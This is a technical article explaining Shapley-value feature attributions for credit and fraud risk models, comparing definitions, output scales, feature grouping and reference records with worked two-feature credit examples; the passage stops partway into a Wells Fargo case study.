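# Shapley-value explanations of credit and fraud risk models: the competing definitions and how they differ

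## Risk scores, Shapley values and what the theory leaves open

Banks, card issuers and payment firms use statistical models to estimate how likely a borrower is to default or a payment is to be fraudulent. Most of these models are tabular classifiers. Each case is one row of a table, and each column, or feature, holds one fact about the case, such as income, the age of the oldest account, the share of a card limit in use, or the time since the last purchase. The firm trains the model on past cases with known outcomes. The model then gives each new case a risk score, usually an estimated probability of default or fraud, which the firm compares with a cutoff. A lender declines applications that score above the cutoff, and a fraud team holds transactions that do so for review.

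A Shapley-value explanation takes one such score, subtracts a comparison score, such as the average over all applicants, and divides the difference among the features. The case being explained is called the explained record, and each feature's share is its attribution. The method comes from cooperative game theory, the study of how players divide what they earn together. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues, 2026; XAI is short for explainable AI) describes it as the de facto standard for feature attribution.

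Many risk models compute a score in log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1−p) for a probability p, and then convert it into a probability. A logistic regression multiplies each feature by a fixed weight and adds the products to a constant, so each product is that feature's contribution to the score. A gradient-boosted model adds up the outputs of many small decision trees. It has no such weights, because the effect of one feature may depend on the values of several others, so a lender that uses one needs another way to divide the score among the features.

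People want explanations of scores for different purposes. Datta, Sen and Zick note in *Algorithmic Transparency via Quantitative Input Influence* that an applicant may learn that wrong information led to a refusal, or which factor to improve before reapplying, and that an oversight body may want to know whether a model discriminates. US lenders must also give refused applicants a statement of reasons, called an adverse action notice. In fraud work, the reader is usually an in-house analyst with little time for each case. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues, most of whom work at the fraud-detection company Feedzai, showed analysts the model's score, a bar chart of Shapley attributions and a few reasons in plain words. The analysts then marked each case as risk or no risk.

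### A credit model with two features

Two yes-or-no features are enough to compare the competing definitions by hand. Let U be 1 if an applicant's card balance takes up most of the card limit (high utilisation), and let D be 1 if the applicant has recently missed a payment. The lender declines applications that score above 15%.

| U (high utilisation) | D (missed payment) | Share of applicants | Score | Log-odds | Decision |
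|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 60% | 4% | −3.18 | accept |
| 1 | 0 | 15% | 10% | −2.20 | accept |
| 0 | 1 | 5% | 20% | −1.39 | decline |
| 1 | 1 | 20% | 40% | −0.41 | decline |

The scores come from an additive logistic regression. The log-odds start at −3.18, high utilisation adds 0.98, and a missed payment adds 1.79. High utilisation therefore multiplies the odds by 8/3 and a missed payment multiplies them by 6, whatever the value of the other feature. The effects are not additive in probability. High utilisation raises the score by 6 percentage points for an applicant with a clean payment record and by 20 points for one who has missed a payment.

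The two features are also correlated. Of the applicants with high utilisation, 57% have missed a payment, compared with about 8% of the others. The average score over all applicants is 12.9%. The record to be explained, (1,1), is an applicant with high utilisation and a missed payment, who scores 40% and is refused. At this cutoff the decision depends only on the missed payment, although both features affect the score.

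### How the Shapley value divides a payoff

A cooperative game consists of a set N of d players and a function v that gives, for every group S of players, the amount v(S) the group can earn without the others. The empty group earns nothing, so v(∅) = 0. Game theorists call v the characteristic function, while researchers in model explanation usually call it the value function.

Shapley's *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics* (1967) includes an example of a market in gloves. A left and a right glove make a pair worth one dollar, and odd gloves are worthless. Suppose Ann owns a left glove, and Ben and Carl own a right glove each. The three arrive in random order, and each receives whatever their arrival adds to the group's earnings. Ann adds the dollar unless she comes first, so she adds it in four of the six possible orders. Ben adds it only in the order Ann, Ben, Carl,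 and Carl only in the order Ann, Carl, Ben. The average amounts, 2/3 of a dollar for Ann and 1/6 each for Ben and Carl, are the Shapley values of the game.

Written for any game, with P(i, O) for the set of players who come before i in the order O, the rule is

$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{d!}\sum_{O}\Bigl(v(P(i,O)\cup\{i\}) - v(P(i,O))\Bigr)$$

Many orders put the same players before i, so one can collect them and sum over groups instead:

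$$\phi_i = \sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\Bigl(v(S\cup\{i\}) - v(S)\Bigr)$$

The fraction is the probability that exactly the members of S come before i in a random order, as *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a survey of such methods, points out. For Ann it is 1/3 for the empty group, 1/6 each for Ben alone and Carl alone, and 1/3 for the two together. She adds 0 dollars to the empty group and 1 dollar to each of the others, so the weighted sum is again 2/3.

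Four axioms single out this rule. Štrumbelj and Kononenko (2010), in *An Efficient Explanation of Individual Classifications using Game Theory*, state them as follows, with additivity as their name for linearity:

- Efficiency: the shares of all players add up to v(N), the earnings of the full group.
- Symmetry: if two players add the same amount to every group that contains neither of them, they receive the same share.
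- Dummy: a player who adds nothing to any group receives nothing.
- Linearity: if the payoffs of one game are the sum of the payoffs of two others, each player's share in it is the sum of that player's shares in the two.

Shapley's 1953 list had only three axioms. The Encyclopedia of Mathematics entry *Shapley value* gives the original version of efficiency, which says that if any group's earnings depend only on which members of some set T are in it, the members of T together receive v(T). When T contains every player, this is ordinary efficiency. When T contains everyone except a dummy player, the others share all of v(N), so ordinary efficiency leaves the dummy with zero.

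The axioms allow only one rule. In a game where a group T earns an amount c when all its members are present, and nobody else matters, the dummy axiom gives outsiders nothing, symmetry gives the members of T equal shares, and efficiency makes each share c/|T|. Every game is a sum of such games in exactly one way, so linearity fixes the shares in all games. Štrumbelj and Kononenko call the amounts c interactions. In the glove market, Ann and Ben have an interaction of 1, Ann and Carl have another of 1, and the trio has one of −1 because only one pair can form. Ann's share is therefore 1/2 + 1/2 − 1/3 = 2/3, as before.

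### From players to features

Shapley-value explanations of a score treat the features of the record as players and the model's output as their joint earnings. Shapley published the value in 1953. Statisticians later used it to divide the fit of a linear regression among its variables, which describes the whole data set rather than a single prediction. In 2009 Štrumbelj, Kononenko and Robnik-Šikonja applied it to individual predictions, retraining the model on every subset of features. A year later Štrumbelj and Kononenko dropped the retraining and replaced missing features with values drawn uniformly from their whole range. In 2016 Datta and colleagues proposed Quantitative Input Influence (QII), which replaces inputs with random values from the population to break their correlation with the other inputs. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) showed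 that six existing explanation methods share one additive form and introduced SHAP (Shapley additive explanations), the name most practitioners now use for the approach.

The Shapley value is computed over all subsets of features, whereas older general methods changed one feature at a time and recorded how far the prediction moved. Štrumbelj and Kononenko show how the older approach fails with the expression "1 OR 1". If either input is hidden, the result is still certain to be 1, so a one-at-a-time method finds both inputs irrelevant. If a lender refused anyone with either of two warning flags, such a method would likewise find both flags irrelevant for an applicant who had both. Under the Shapley rule, Štrumbelj and Kononenko count the result with nothing known as 3/4, since three of the four possible input pairs give 1, and the result with one or both inputs known as 1. Each input then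 gets 1/8, and the two shares add up to the difference between 3/4 and 1.

The 3/4 depends on the choice to treat zeros and ones as equally likely. If each flag instead occurs independently in one applicant out of ten, then with the same refusal rule and the same applicant, the chance that a random applicant has at least one flag is 0.19, and each of the refused applicant's flags gets a Shapley value of 0.405.

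The difficulty is general. In the glove market v is part of the description, because anyone can see what Ann and Ben earn without Carl. A credit model has no output for "high utilisation, payment history unknown". It needs a number in every column, and whoever explains the score has to decide which number to put where a feature is absent. Nearly all the proposals fit one formula. Write f for the model, x for the explained record, and p for a background distribution, from which the values of the absent features come:

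$$v(S) = \mathbb{E}_{X\sim p}\, f\bigl(x_S, X_{N\setminus S}\bigr)$$

v(S) is the average score over records in which the features in S keep their values from x and the others take values from the distribution p. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues treat Shapley values as a family of definitions, one for each choice of p. The distribution may put all its weight on a single reference record, follow the rows of a population or cover each feature's range evenly. It may also depend on S, for instance by including only records that match x on the features in S. The formula doesn't cover retraining a model for every subset, which would take about a million models with 20 features.

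When all features are known, v(N) is the model's actual score f(x) for every choice of p. The value with no features known, v(∅), is the average score over the background. The game requires v(∅) to be zero, but this average rarely is, so explainers subtract it from every v(S). The Shapley formula uses only differences between values of v, so the subtraction doesn't change the attributions, which add up to f(x) − v(∅).

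For the explained applicant with both marks the formula has only two weights, each equal to 1/2:

$$\phi_U = \tfrac12\bigl(v(U)-v(\emptyset)\bigr)+\tfrac12\bigl(40\%-v(D)\bigr)$$

$$\phi_D = \tfrac12\bigl(v(D)-v(\emptyset)\bigr)+\tfrac12\bigl(40\%-v(U)\bigr)$$

The two attributions, φ_D for the missed payment and φ_U for utilisation, sum to 40% − v(∅), and their difference, φ_D − φ_U, is v(D) − v(U). Besides the 40%, they therefore depend on v(∅), v(D) and v(U), and the table of scores does not contain these three values.

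The value v(U) is the expected score when one knows only that utilisation is high. It is 10% if the unknown payment record is replaced with a clean one, 17.5% if the record is drawn at random from all applicants, a quarter of whom have missed a payment, and 27.1% if it is drawn at random from applicants with high utilisation. All three figures are exact calculations from the table.

### What the uniqueness theorem covers

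Advocates of Shapley explanations often justify them by the uniqueness theorem, because only one method has the desirable properties. The theorem is correct, but it takes the game's characteristic function v as given. Shapley's 1953 paper, reprinted as *A value for n-person games* (2009), lists among its assumptions that characteristic functions represent games adequately. In 1967 Shapley warned that such a function is "not always an adequate description of the game", for example when players can make threats that would also harm themselves. Lundberg and Lee likewise state their theorem "for a given simplified input mapping", the rule that determines what the model receives when features are missing.

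Their own paper contains more than one such rule. It defines SHAP by the expected score given the known features. To make the computation practical, it then assumes that features are independent and draws the absent ones without regard to the known ones. In the credit example, the two rules give 27.1% and 17.5%.

*The Explanation Game* (Merrick and Taly, 2019) shows how much such choices can change an explanation. In its example, a moving company's model recommends every male applicant and nobody else. The data also record whether applicants lift well, but the model ignores this. Half of the applicants are men who lift well, 40% are men who do not, and 10% are women who do not. The applicant being explained is a man who lifts well, and his score is 1. SHAP's definition by conditional expectation gives 0.05 each to his sex and his lifting. KernelSHAP, the sampling method from the same 2017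 paper, gives 0.10 to sex and nothing to lifting, as does QII. Štrumbelj and Kononenko's method, which draws feature values evenly, gives 0.50 to sex and nothing to lifting. These figures are exact, so the differences do not come from sampling error.

The share for lifting does not breach the dummy axiom, because lifting is not a dummy in this game. The average score is 0.9 over all applicants but 1 among good lifters, since every good lifter in the data is a man. Learning that the applicant lifts well therefore raises v from 0.9 to 1. An auditor who took the result as a description of the model would conclude that sex and lifting ability affect its scores equally, when it selects on sex alone.

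Sundararajan and Najmi (2020), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, trace such surprises to the use of two functions, the model f and the value function v. The axioms constrain the attributions through v, but people who rely on them are thinking of f, and a property of f need not carry over to v. Sundararajan and Najmi write that the variety of results renders the uniqueness theorem "meaningless". Their own analysis doesn't support so strong a claim, since they also grant that the earlier theorems hold for v. But the theorem gives no basis for choosing one value function over another.

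One of their examples needs a qualification, because attributions under conditional expectations are linear as long as the set of players stays the same. They add two functions, y² and x, and find that y gets 13.25 in the sum, where linearity would lead one to expect 22.5 + 0. But the 22.5 comes from a game in which y is the only player. If x and y are both players in all three games, y gets 11.25 from y² and 2 from x, which add up to 13.25. The dummy problem remains, because y gets 2 from a function that does not contain it.

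The 2017 proof also had a gap, because its conditions don't make the symmetry axiom redundant, as Lundberg and Lee had argued they did. Sundararajan and Najmi give a counterexample in which the model multiplies three features, all equal to 1 in the explained record, and the attribution method always adds them in the same order. This method satisfies the conditions, but when ones are rare in the background data, it gives the last feature nearly all of the attribution, even though the three features play identical roles. *Mathematically rigorous proofs for Shapley explanations* (2025) restores a form of symmetry to the assumptions and proves uniqueness. Its theorem, too, takes the model, the record and the rule for missing features as given.

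*Beyond Shapley Values* (2025) goes further, arguing that the axioms govern only how one condenses the 2^d values of v into d attributions, and that no way of condensing them can make up for a poor v. It attributes SHAP's appeal mostly to efficiency, the guarantee that the attributions add up to the prediction, and considers the choice of value function the most important decision in the procedure. The credit example supports this. With two features, the four axioms fully determine the attributions once v is chosen, yet v(U) alone can range from 10% to 27.1% depending on that choice.

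Sundararajan and Najmi obtain a uniqueness theorem about the model itself by narrowing the question to a comparison between the explained record and one reference record. They state the axioms for the model f and add two conditions. A change of units must not alter an attribution, and if the model's output never falls as a feature rises, a higher value of that feature must not lower its attribution. Only the Shapley value that replaces absent features with the reference record's values meets all of these requirements. If the second condition is replaced with a requirement of proportionality, the unique method becomes Integrated Gradients, which adds up the model's slopes along the straight line between the two records. For the cube of x₁ + x₂, with a reference record of zeros and an explained record of (5, 1), the Shapley method gives 170 and 46 and Integrated Gradients gives 180 and 36.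 Integrated Gradients needs a model with slopes, which rules out boosted trees. That leaves the Shapley method for the tree models common in credit and fraud work, and the lender still has to choose the reference record.

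## Fixing the question, the output scale and the names

A Shapley-value explanation compares a record with one or more reference records, and the person who asks for it usually has a comparison in mind. Merrick and Taly draw on work in cognitive psychology holding that people explain a surprising outcome by contrasting it with one they regard as normal. For example, a student with a B+ wants to know what kept the work from an A−, so the submissions that earned an A− make a better comparison than all the submissions. Merrick and Taly conclude that whoever wants the explanation should choose the reference records deliberately instead of leaving the choice to the software. They call their procedure "formulate, approximate, explain".

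### Formulate, approximate, explain

Formulating an explanation means asking "why this score rather than those?", which fixes the group that supplies the references. Merrick and Taly tried this on a default model for Lending Club, an online loan marketplace, with a cutoff that accepted 15% of applications. One high-income borrower scored 0.28, high enough to be refused. With all applications as the reference group, about 85% of them refusals and their average score 0.14, the attributions were 0.10 for the number of recently opened accounts, 0.03 for the address, and 0.00 for credit score, income and debt-to-income ratio. With only accepted applications, which averaged 0.05, the attributions for those last three features were 0.02, 0.02 and 0.03.

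The attribution against the chosen group can be approximated by drawing a sample from the group, computing Shapley values against each sampled record separately, and averaging them. This works because Shapley values are linear, provided that the draw does not depend on which features are known. The spread of the separate values gives the uncertainty of the average. With N sampled records, the 95% interval is the average plus or minus 1.96 standard deviations divided by √N. In a model of hourly bicycle rentals, 100 sampled records gave the hour of day an attribution of −10, with an interval from −36 to 15. Using the full test set narrowed the interval to between 0.0 and 5.1, so the first estimate probably had the wrong sign.

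The last step is to summarize the individual comparisons, usually by averaging them, but the average can mislead. Over the full test set, the average attribution to the hour of day was only about 3 rentals because positive and negative values cancelled, yet the hour received the largest attribution of any feature in more than 60% of the comparisons. Merrick and Taly suggest grouping the references that give similar attributions. They did this for a person who had received a surprisingly low score from an income model. Capital gains received −0.03 on average, but −0.70 against a cluster that held 4.4% of the references.

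### Who is asking

In *Rational Shapley Values*, Watson (2022) argues that the right explanation depends on who asks and why. In one example, two applicants have identical records and the same disappointing credit score. More education or more savings would help them equally and at equal cost, but one wants to go back to school and the other wants to save, so Watson would explain their scores differently. A lender can hardly ask every applicant about such preferences, and would probably struggle to defend two explanations of the same record. It can, however, plan for the main kinds of reader, because there are only a few.

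A refused applicant wants to know why they were refused rather than accepted, which suggests using accepted applicants as references, but the lender still has to decide which ones. In the two-feature credit model, the refused applicant scores 40%. An accepted applicant who also has high utilisation scores 10%, and the missed payment accounts for the whole 30-point gap. If the reference is an accepted applicant with neither high utilisation nor a missed payment, utilisation accounts for part of the gap. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (Sudjianto and Burakov, 2026) reports a credit simulation in which choosing different accepted applicants changed the leading factor for 32% of refusals.

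Fraud analysts in the study by Oliveira e Silva and colleagues also saw the raw feature values and the score's percentile among all cases. The percentile compares the case with the whole population, so an explanation that matches it would answer "what sets this transaction apart from ordinary ones?" That comparison may help less in a queue of high-scoring transactions, since most of them differ from ordinary ones in similar ways. An analyst clearing false alarms might learn more from a comparison with earlier alerts that proved harmless.

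A model validator, who checks a model on the firm's behalf, wants to know which inputs affect the score and whether any of them should not. When the question concerns only the model, Watson recommends replacing absent features without regard to the known ones, because the validator can then accept artificial combinations of values. For questions about real applicants, Watson prefers replacements that respect the links between features.

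### Log-odds, probability or decision

A risk model has at least three outputs that one could explain: the log-odds, the probability and the decision. For the refused applicant and a reference applicant with neither mark, they give these attributions:

| Output explained | Reference | Refused applicant | High utilisation | Missed payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-odds | −3.18 | −0.41 | 0.98 | 1.79 |
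| Probability | 4% | 40% | 13 points | 23 points |
| Decision (1 = decline) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The order in which the features are added affects their contributions in probability but not in log-odds. In probability, the 13 points for high utilisation are the average of the 6 it adds without a missed payment and the 20 it adds with one. The decision depends only on the missed payment, so utilisation's contribution to the decision is zero.

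Each row adds up to its own total, so the sums give no reason to prefer one row over another. Explaining the decision fits a refusal most directly, but it ignores how far a score lies from the cutoff. Kumar and Chandran (2021), in *Is Shapley Explanation for a model unique?*, also show that these attributions jump at the cutoff, so two nearly identical applicants on either side of it can receive very different explanations. They note that a bank that uses the model to forecast its default rate works with probabilities.

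When replacement values come from many records, the explainer must also choose whether to average the model's outputs before or after converting them from log-odds to probabilities. Sudjianto and Burakov give an example in which the model's log-odds are 0 or 4 with equal chance. The average is 2, which corresponds to a probability of 88%. But the two probabilities are 50% and 98.2%, which average to 74.1%, or 1.05 in log-odds. If the model is right, 74.1% of such borrowers will default, so averaging the log-odds first overstates the group's risk.

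The credit model has the opposite bias. Its average log-odds over all applicants are −2.39, equivalent to a probability of 8.4%, while its average probability is 12.9%. A log-odds explanation of the refused applicant therefore starts well below the portfolio's expected default rate. Sudjianto and Burakov use a mixed rule to measure how informative a credit characteristic is about default. They average probabilities for each subset of known features and convert each average to log-odds, so the shares add up in log-odds and the explanation starts from the overall default rate.

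The output scale can change the sign of an attribution. Kumar and Chandran work out the formulas for a model with two independent, normally distributed features. If both features of an applicant are average, both attributions are zero in log-odds. In probability they are positive when the average log-odds are above zero and, by symmetry, negative when they are below zero, as in most credit portfolios. An unknown feature spreads out the possible log-odds, and at low probabilities this spread raises the average probability, because the curve that converts log-odds to probability bends upwards there. Learning that the feature is average removes its spread and lowers the expected probability. A feature slightly on the risky side of average can therefore count against the applicant in log-odds but in their favour in probability. The scale can also change the ranking of features, because two features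 with equal log-odds attributions may receive unequal probability attributions if one varies more across applicants.

Probability attributions shrink when predictions are near 0 or 1. *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (2026), an audit of decision models whose top probability often exceeds 0.95, describes a prediction supported by two redundant cues. Removing one cue lowers the log-odds from 4.5 to 2.8, which cuts the odds from 90 to 1 to about 16 to 1, but the probability falls only from 0.989 to 0.943. The same thing happens in any fraud model that gives very high scores. The audit's remedy is to convert the probabilities to log-odds before attributing them, which requires no further model runs.

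The tree explainer in SHAP explains a model's raw output unless the user chooses another scale. For XGBoost and LightGBM classifiers the raw output is the log-odds, whereas for a scikit-learn random forest it is a probability, so explanations of two candidate models for the same loan product can be in different units. Adding log-odds attributions to the starting value and converting the sum gives the model's probability, but converting each attribution separately doesn't give shares of that probability.

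### What counts as one player

Utilisation is the card balance divided by the limit, and a model may use all three fields. Suppose an applicant owes $900 on a limit of $1,000, and the reference applicant owes $500 on a limit of $5,000. If the fields are separate players, the calculation will include a record with a balance of $900, a limit of $5,000 and a utilisation of 90%. No applicant could have this record, because that balance and limit give a utilisation of 18%. Sudjianto and Burakov avoid this by treating the three fields as one player, which they call a block, and replacing them together. In home-equity credit data from the scoring company FICO, they put 21 fields into six blocks. An exact calculation then needs 64 model evaluations per reference record, compared with about 2.1 million for separate fields.

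The Shapley value of a block of fields, treated as one player, can differ from the sum of the fields' separate values. Shapley values split each interaction equally among the players involved, so if card balance, card limit and a missed payment interact, balance and limit together receive two thirds of that interaction as separate players but half of it as one block. An additive logistic regression has no interactions in log-odds, so for a fixed reference record the two totals are equal on that scale, but they generally differ in probability.

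Chen, Chen and Ye (2024), in *Why Groups Matter*, use overdue payments to show that separate fields make the result depend on how the payments are recorded. Their logistic model adds up −10, the number of payments less than three months overdue, twice the number more than three months overdue, and a third feature, income. The applicant has the values 0, 40 and 20, and the reference record has zeros. These values are so large that either the 40 or the 20 alone raises the score from almost 0 to almost 1, so the two overdue fields together receive half and income receives the other half.

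Suppose the lender now records the total number of overdue payments and the number over three months, which gives the values 40, 40 and 20. With the weights adjusted to match, every score stays the same. But any one of the three fields is now enough for a score near 1, so each receives a third, and the overdue fields together receive two thirds. If the overdue history is treated as a single block, it receives one half under both ways of recording it.

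Categorical features raise the same issue, because many models store one category as several yes-or-no columns. The documentation for Seldon's machine-learning software describes an option that adds up these columns' SHAP values to report one value per variable. The sum is convenient to read, but it is not generally the value the variable would receive if it were treated as a single player.

If readers need figures for single fields, the Owen value divides a block's value among its members. It averages only over orders in which the members of a block arrive together, so the field values add up to the block's value. For the card block, the calculation still includes impossible combinations of balance, limit and utilisation. A refused applicant who sees only the block's value, labelled "revolving credit", cannot tell whether the balance was too high or the limit too low.

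### One set of names

In the table, x is the explained record, r a reference record, S the set of known features and A the set of absent ones. R_j is the allowed range of feature j, Y a chosen range of scores, y* a target score and X^c an altered version of the explained record.

| Name | Values of the absent features | Other names | Described by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed-baseline | $X_A = r_A$ | Baseline Shapley, BShap, single-reference | Sundararajan and Najmi |
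| Marginal | $X_A \sim p(X_A)$ | interventional (in SHAP software), input distribution | Lundberg and Lee |
| Joint-marginal | $X_A \sim \prod_{j\in A} p(X_j)$ | product of marginals | Datta and colleagues |
| Uniform | $X_A \sim \prod_{j\in A} \mathrm{Unif}(R_j)$ | IME | Štrumbelj and Kononenko |
| Conditional | $X_A \sim p(X_A \mid X_S = x_S)$ | observational, conditional expectation, on-manifold | Lundberg and Lee |
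| Causal | $X_A \sim p(X_A \mid do(X_S = x_S))$ | interventional (in causal work) | Watson |
| Filtered | $X_A \sim p(X_A \mid f(X) \in Y)$ | filtered conditional | Merrick and Taly |
| Counterfactual | $X_A \sim p(X^c_A \mid f(X^c) \approx y^*)$ | search counterfactual | Oliveira e Silva and colleagues |

"Interventional" is the most confusing of these names. In SHAP software it means marginal, so the program sets the known features in the model's input and draws the others without regard to those values. In causal work, including Watson's, it means setting the known features in the world, written do(X_S = x_S), which also changes the features they affect. Suppose missed payments push up utilisation and nothing else links the two. The expected score of an applicant known only to have missed a payment is then 27% in the software's sense and 36% in the causal sense.

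Chen, Covert and colleagues (2022), in *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions*, explain that the software's usage can also be read causally, with the intervention acting on the numbers entering the model and no links among features in the causal graph. They prefer "marginal" to avoid the ambiguity, but others still call the marginal version interventional, including Mohammadi, Reznikov and colleagues (2026) in *QuadraSHAP*.

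Merrick and Taly coined the term "joint-marginal" for the product of single-feature distributions, which treats all the features as independent. Chen, Covert and colleagues call this the "product of marginals", which is clearer because "joint" suggests that the features stay together. The marginal version does keep the absent features together, because it takes their values from the same row of the population.

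"Baseline" can mean either the reference record or the starting value v(∅), which is a score. Kumar and Chandran use it for the starting value, but in "Baseline Shapley" it means the record.

The "filtered conditional" version proposed by Oliveira e Silva and colleagues conditions on the model's output, for example by using only records with accepted scores. The conditional version instead matches records to the applicant's known values. With the accepted-scores filter, a refused applicant with high utilisation and one with low utilisation are compared with the same group.

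## Comparing an applicant with one reference record

The simplest way to fill in absent features is to copy them from one other record. Under fixed-baseline Shapley values, the features in S keep the applicant's values and all the others take the values of the reference record r:

$$v(S) = f(x_S, r_{N\setminus S})$$

Each v(S) is then the model's score for a single hybrid of the two records, so there is no distribution to estimate and no sampling error. Ten features give at most 1,024 hybrids.

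The earlier comparison of output scales used this method on the refused applicant, with a reference applicant who had neither high utilisation nor a missed payment. High utilisation received 13 points and the missed payment 23. The 23 is the average of the 16 points the missed payment adds if it is included before high utilisation and the 30 it adds if it is included after.

In log-odds, the attributions of 0.98 and 1.79 are the terms of the regression. A numerical feature's attribution is its weight times the difference between the applicant's value and the reference value. Attributions are also the model's terms in any other model that adds up its features.

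### What the method guarantees

The attributions always add up to f(x) − f(r). A feature the model does not use gets zero, because copying it from one record to the other never changes a score. In the moving-company example, comparing the man who lifts well with a woman who does not assigns the whole difference of 1 to sex and zero to lifting.

A feature also gets zero whenever the applicant and the reference agree on it, even if the model relies on it heavily. Sundararajan and Najmi suggest using this to explain loan refusals. If the reference matches the applicant on age, which the applicant cannot reduce, the explanation includes only things they can change, such as getting a high school diploma. The same reference would hide the effect of age from anyone checking whether the model penalises it.

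The method also guarantees that a feature's attribution is not negative if the risk score never falls as the feature rises and the applicant has a higher value than the reference. This is because switching the feature to the applicant's value never lowers the score. Chen (2025), in *Explaining Risks*, gives the example of past-due payments, which should always count towards the risk of default. Chen also shows that the method preserves rankings between features. Suppose payments more than three months late always raise the score at least as much as shorter delays. If an applicant has at least as many long delays as short ones, and the reference has neither, the long delays receive at least as large an attribution.

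One example in Sundararajan and Najmi's own paper violates the sign rule. They explain the minimum of two inputs, 5 and 1, against a reference of zeros, and report attributions of 2.5 and −1.5. The minimum never falls when either input rises, so neither attribution can be negative. The minimum is 0 for both hybrids, (5, 0) and (0, 1), and 1 for (5, 1), so the correct attributions are 0.5 each.

Sudjianto and Burakov point out that, usefully in practice, the leading reason stays the same when a lender recalibrates a model by multiplying its log-odds by a positive number and adding a constant, as long as the reference record doesn't change. The constant cancels out of every difference, and the multiplier scales all the attributions equally.

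### The uniqueness theorem

Sundararajan and Najmi's uniqueness theorem assumes, as part of the problem definition, that the attributions add up to f(x) − f(r). Its five axioms are linearity, dummy and symmetry, all stated for the model f, and two conditions added in their paper. These are affine scale invariance, which covers changes of zero point as well as units, and demand monotonicity, which concerns features that never lower the output as they rise. Symmetry now also involves the reference. If swapping two features never changes the output, they must get equal attributions whenever they have equal values in the applicant's record and equal values in the reference.

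The proof turns the model into the problem, already studied in economics, of how to share the cost of a service among people who demand different amounts of it. In that problem, the reference is zero demand, and costs never fall as demand rises. Scale invariance lets one shift and flip the features so that the reference is all zeros and the applicant's values are zero or more. A model that decreases in some features can be written as the difference between two models that never decrease, by adding and subtracting a steep enough linear function. By linearity, the attributions are the difference between two sets of cost shares, which a 1999 result by Friedman and Moulin determines.

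The linear function has to rise faster than the model ever falls, so the proof requires the model's slopes to be bounded. Boosted trees do not meet this condition, because their scores jump at every split. One can still compute attributions for boosted trees, but the proof as written does not show that those attributions are unique.

In *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method*, Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn (2022) argue that the uniqueness theorem from cost-sharing does not carry over directly to machine learning. Cost shares are never negative, but attributions often are, and allowing negative values lets in methods that the cost-sharing theorem excludes. They restore uniqueness by adding an axiom, non-decreasing positivity, which forbids negative attributions when the model's output never decreases between the reference and the explained record. They count Sundararajan and Najmi's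 theorems among those affected. However, their counterexample belongs to the Integrated Gradients family, and they test it against a list of axioms that omits demand monotonicity, so it does not provide an alternative method that meets all five axioms above.

Sun and Sundararajan (2011) raise a more general limit of such theorems in *Axiomatic Attribution for Multilinear Functions*. Even if only one method satisfies the axioms across all models, several may satisfy them for the type of model being explained. In the credit example, Integrated Gradients also gives 0.98 to high utilisation and 1.79 to the missed payment in log-odds. In probability it gives them 12.7 and 23.3 points, so the choice between the two methods matters much less than the choice of reference.

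### Zero, mean, median or best values

These are the attributions for the same refused applicant against four different references:

| Reference | Utilisation, missed payment | Reference score | High utilisation | Missed payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither mark | 0, 0 | 4% | 13 points | 23 points |
| Mean of each feature | 0.35, 0.25 | 8.4% | 10.2 points | 21.4 points |
| High utilisation only | 1, 0 | 10% | 0 points | 30 points |
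| Missed payment only | 0, 1 | 20% | 20 points | 0 points |

The lender would also refuse the last reference, so comparing an applicant with it can't explain a refusal. An average record may have the same problem, since a lender that refuses most applicants will often refuse the average one too.

The survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution* lists a record of zeros and the population mean among the common choices of reference, and asks researchers to report which one they used. What a zero means depends on the column. Zero missed payments is excellent, zero income is very poor, and a date of birth of zero is impossible. Chen and colleagues use a linear model of height, weight and gender to show how arbitrary a reference of zeros can be. If the data code men as 0, a man's gender gets an attribution of zero. If the data code men as 1, and the model is adjusted to give the same predictions,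 it gets −10. This doesn't violate scale invariance, which applies only when the reference is recoded along with the applicant. Here the reference stays at zero, so the recoding changes it from a man to a woman.

The mean avoids this problem, because recoding a feature recodes its mean too. But the mean record may not match any real applicant. No applicant has a high-utilisation flag of 0.35, and different types of model handle such a value differently. The logistic regression gives the mean record a score of 8.4%. A tree model that splits each flag at the midpoint between 0 and 1 would treat both flags' means as zeros and score the record at 4%, the same as an applicant with neither flag. In a model with separate fields for balance, limit and utilisation, the average utilisation will rarely equal the average balance divided by the average limit. The mean suits a model that is linear on the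 scale being explained. In log-odds, it gives the refused applicant 0.64 for high utilisation and 1.34 for the missed payment, the same as using each applicant as the reference in turn and averaging the attributions.

The median of each feature is usually a value that some applicant has, though there may be no applicant who has the median value on every feature. Where most people have a clean record, the median is also the best value. In the credit model, for example, the zero, median and best-case references are all the applicant with neither mark. On a feature such as income, the median is a middling value, so a median record can be ideal on some features and ordinary on others.

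A feature does not always have a single neutral value to use as its reference. *Can We Faithfully Represent Masked States to Compute Shapley Values* (2021) proposes learning a reference value for each feature. On German credit data, its learned values gave attributions similar to those of SHAP with varying references, while zero and mean references usually gave conflicting ones. Agreement with SHAP does not make the learned values correct, and they need not be unique. In one of the paper's examples, a feature *a* appears in two products, one containing (a − 0.5) and the other (a + 0.5). Setting *a* to 0.5 makes the first product zero, and setting it to −0.5 makes the second zero, so there is no reason to call one value more neutral than the other.

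Chen and colleagues conclude that one should average over many references instead of using a single fixed one. The choice of reference also affects human readers, and the fraud analysts studied by Oliveira e Silva and colleagues tended to find explanations against a zero reference confusing. However, a single reference lets a lender show exactly which record the applicant was compared with.

### The Wells Fargo case study

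Nair, Feng and colleagues (2022) worked through the method at the US bank Wells Fargo in *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition*. They simulated 50,000 credit-card customers with ten predictors. They took the distribution of each predictor from credit bureau data, but made up the correlations and the link to default. They then trained a neural network to predict default within 18 months. The network had to be monotone in six predictors, so that the predicted risk could only fall with a longer credit history and only rise with overdue accounts, overdue amounts or credit inquiries. On test data its AUC, the chance that it ranks a random defaulter above a random non-defaulter, was 0.797. An unconstrained network scored slightly lower, at 0.787.

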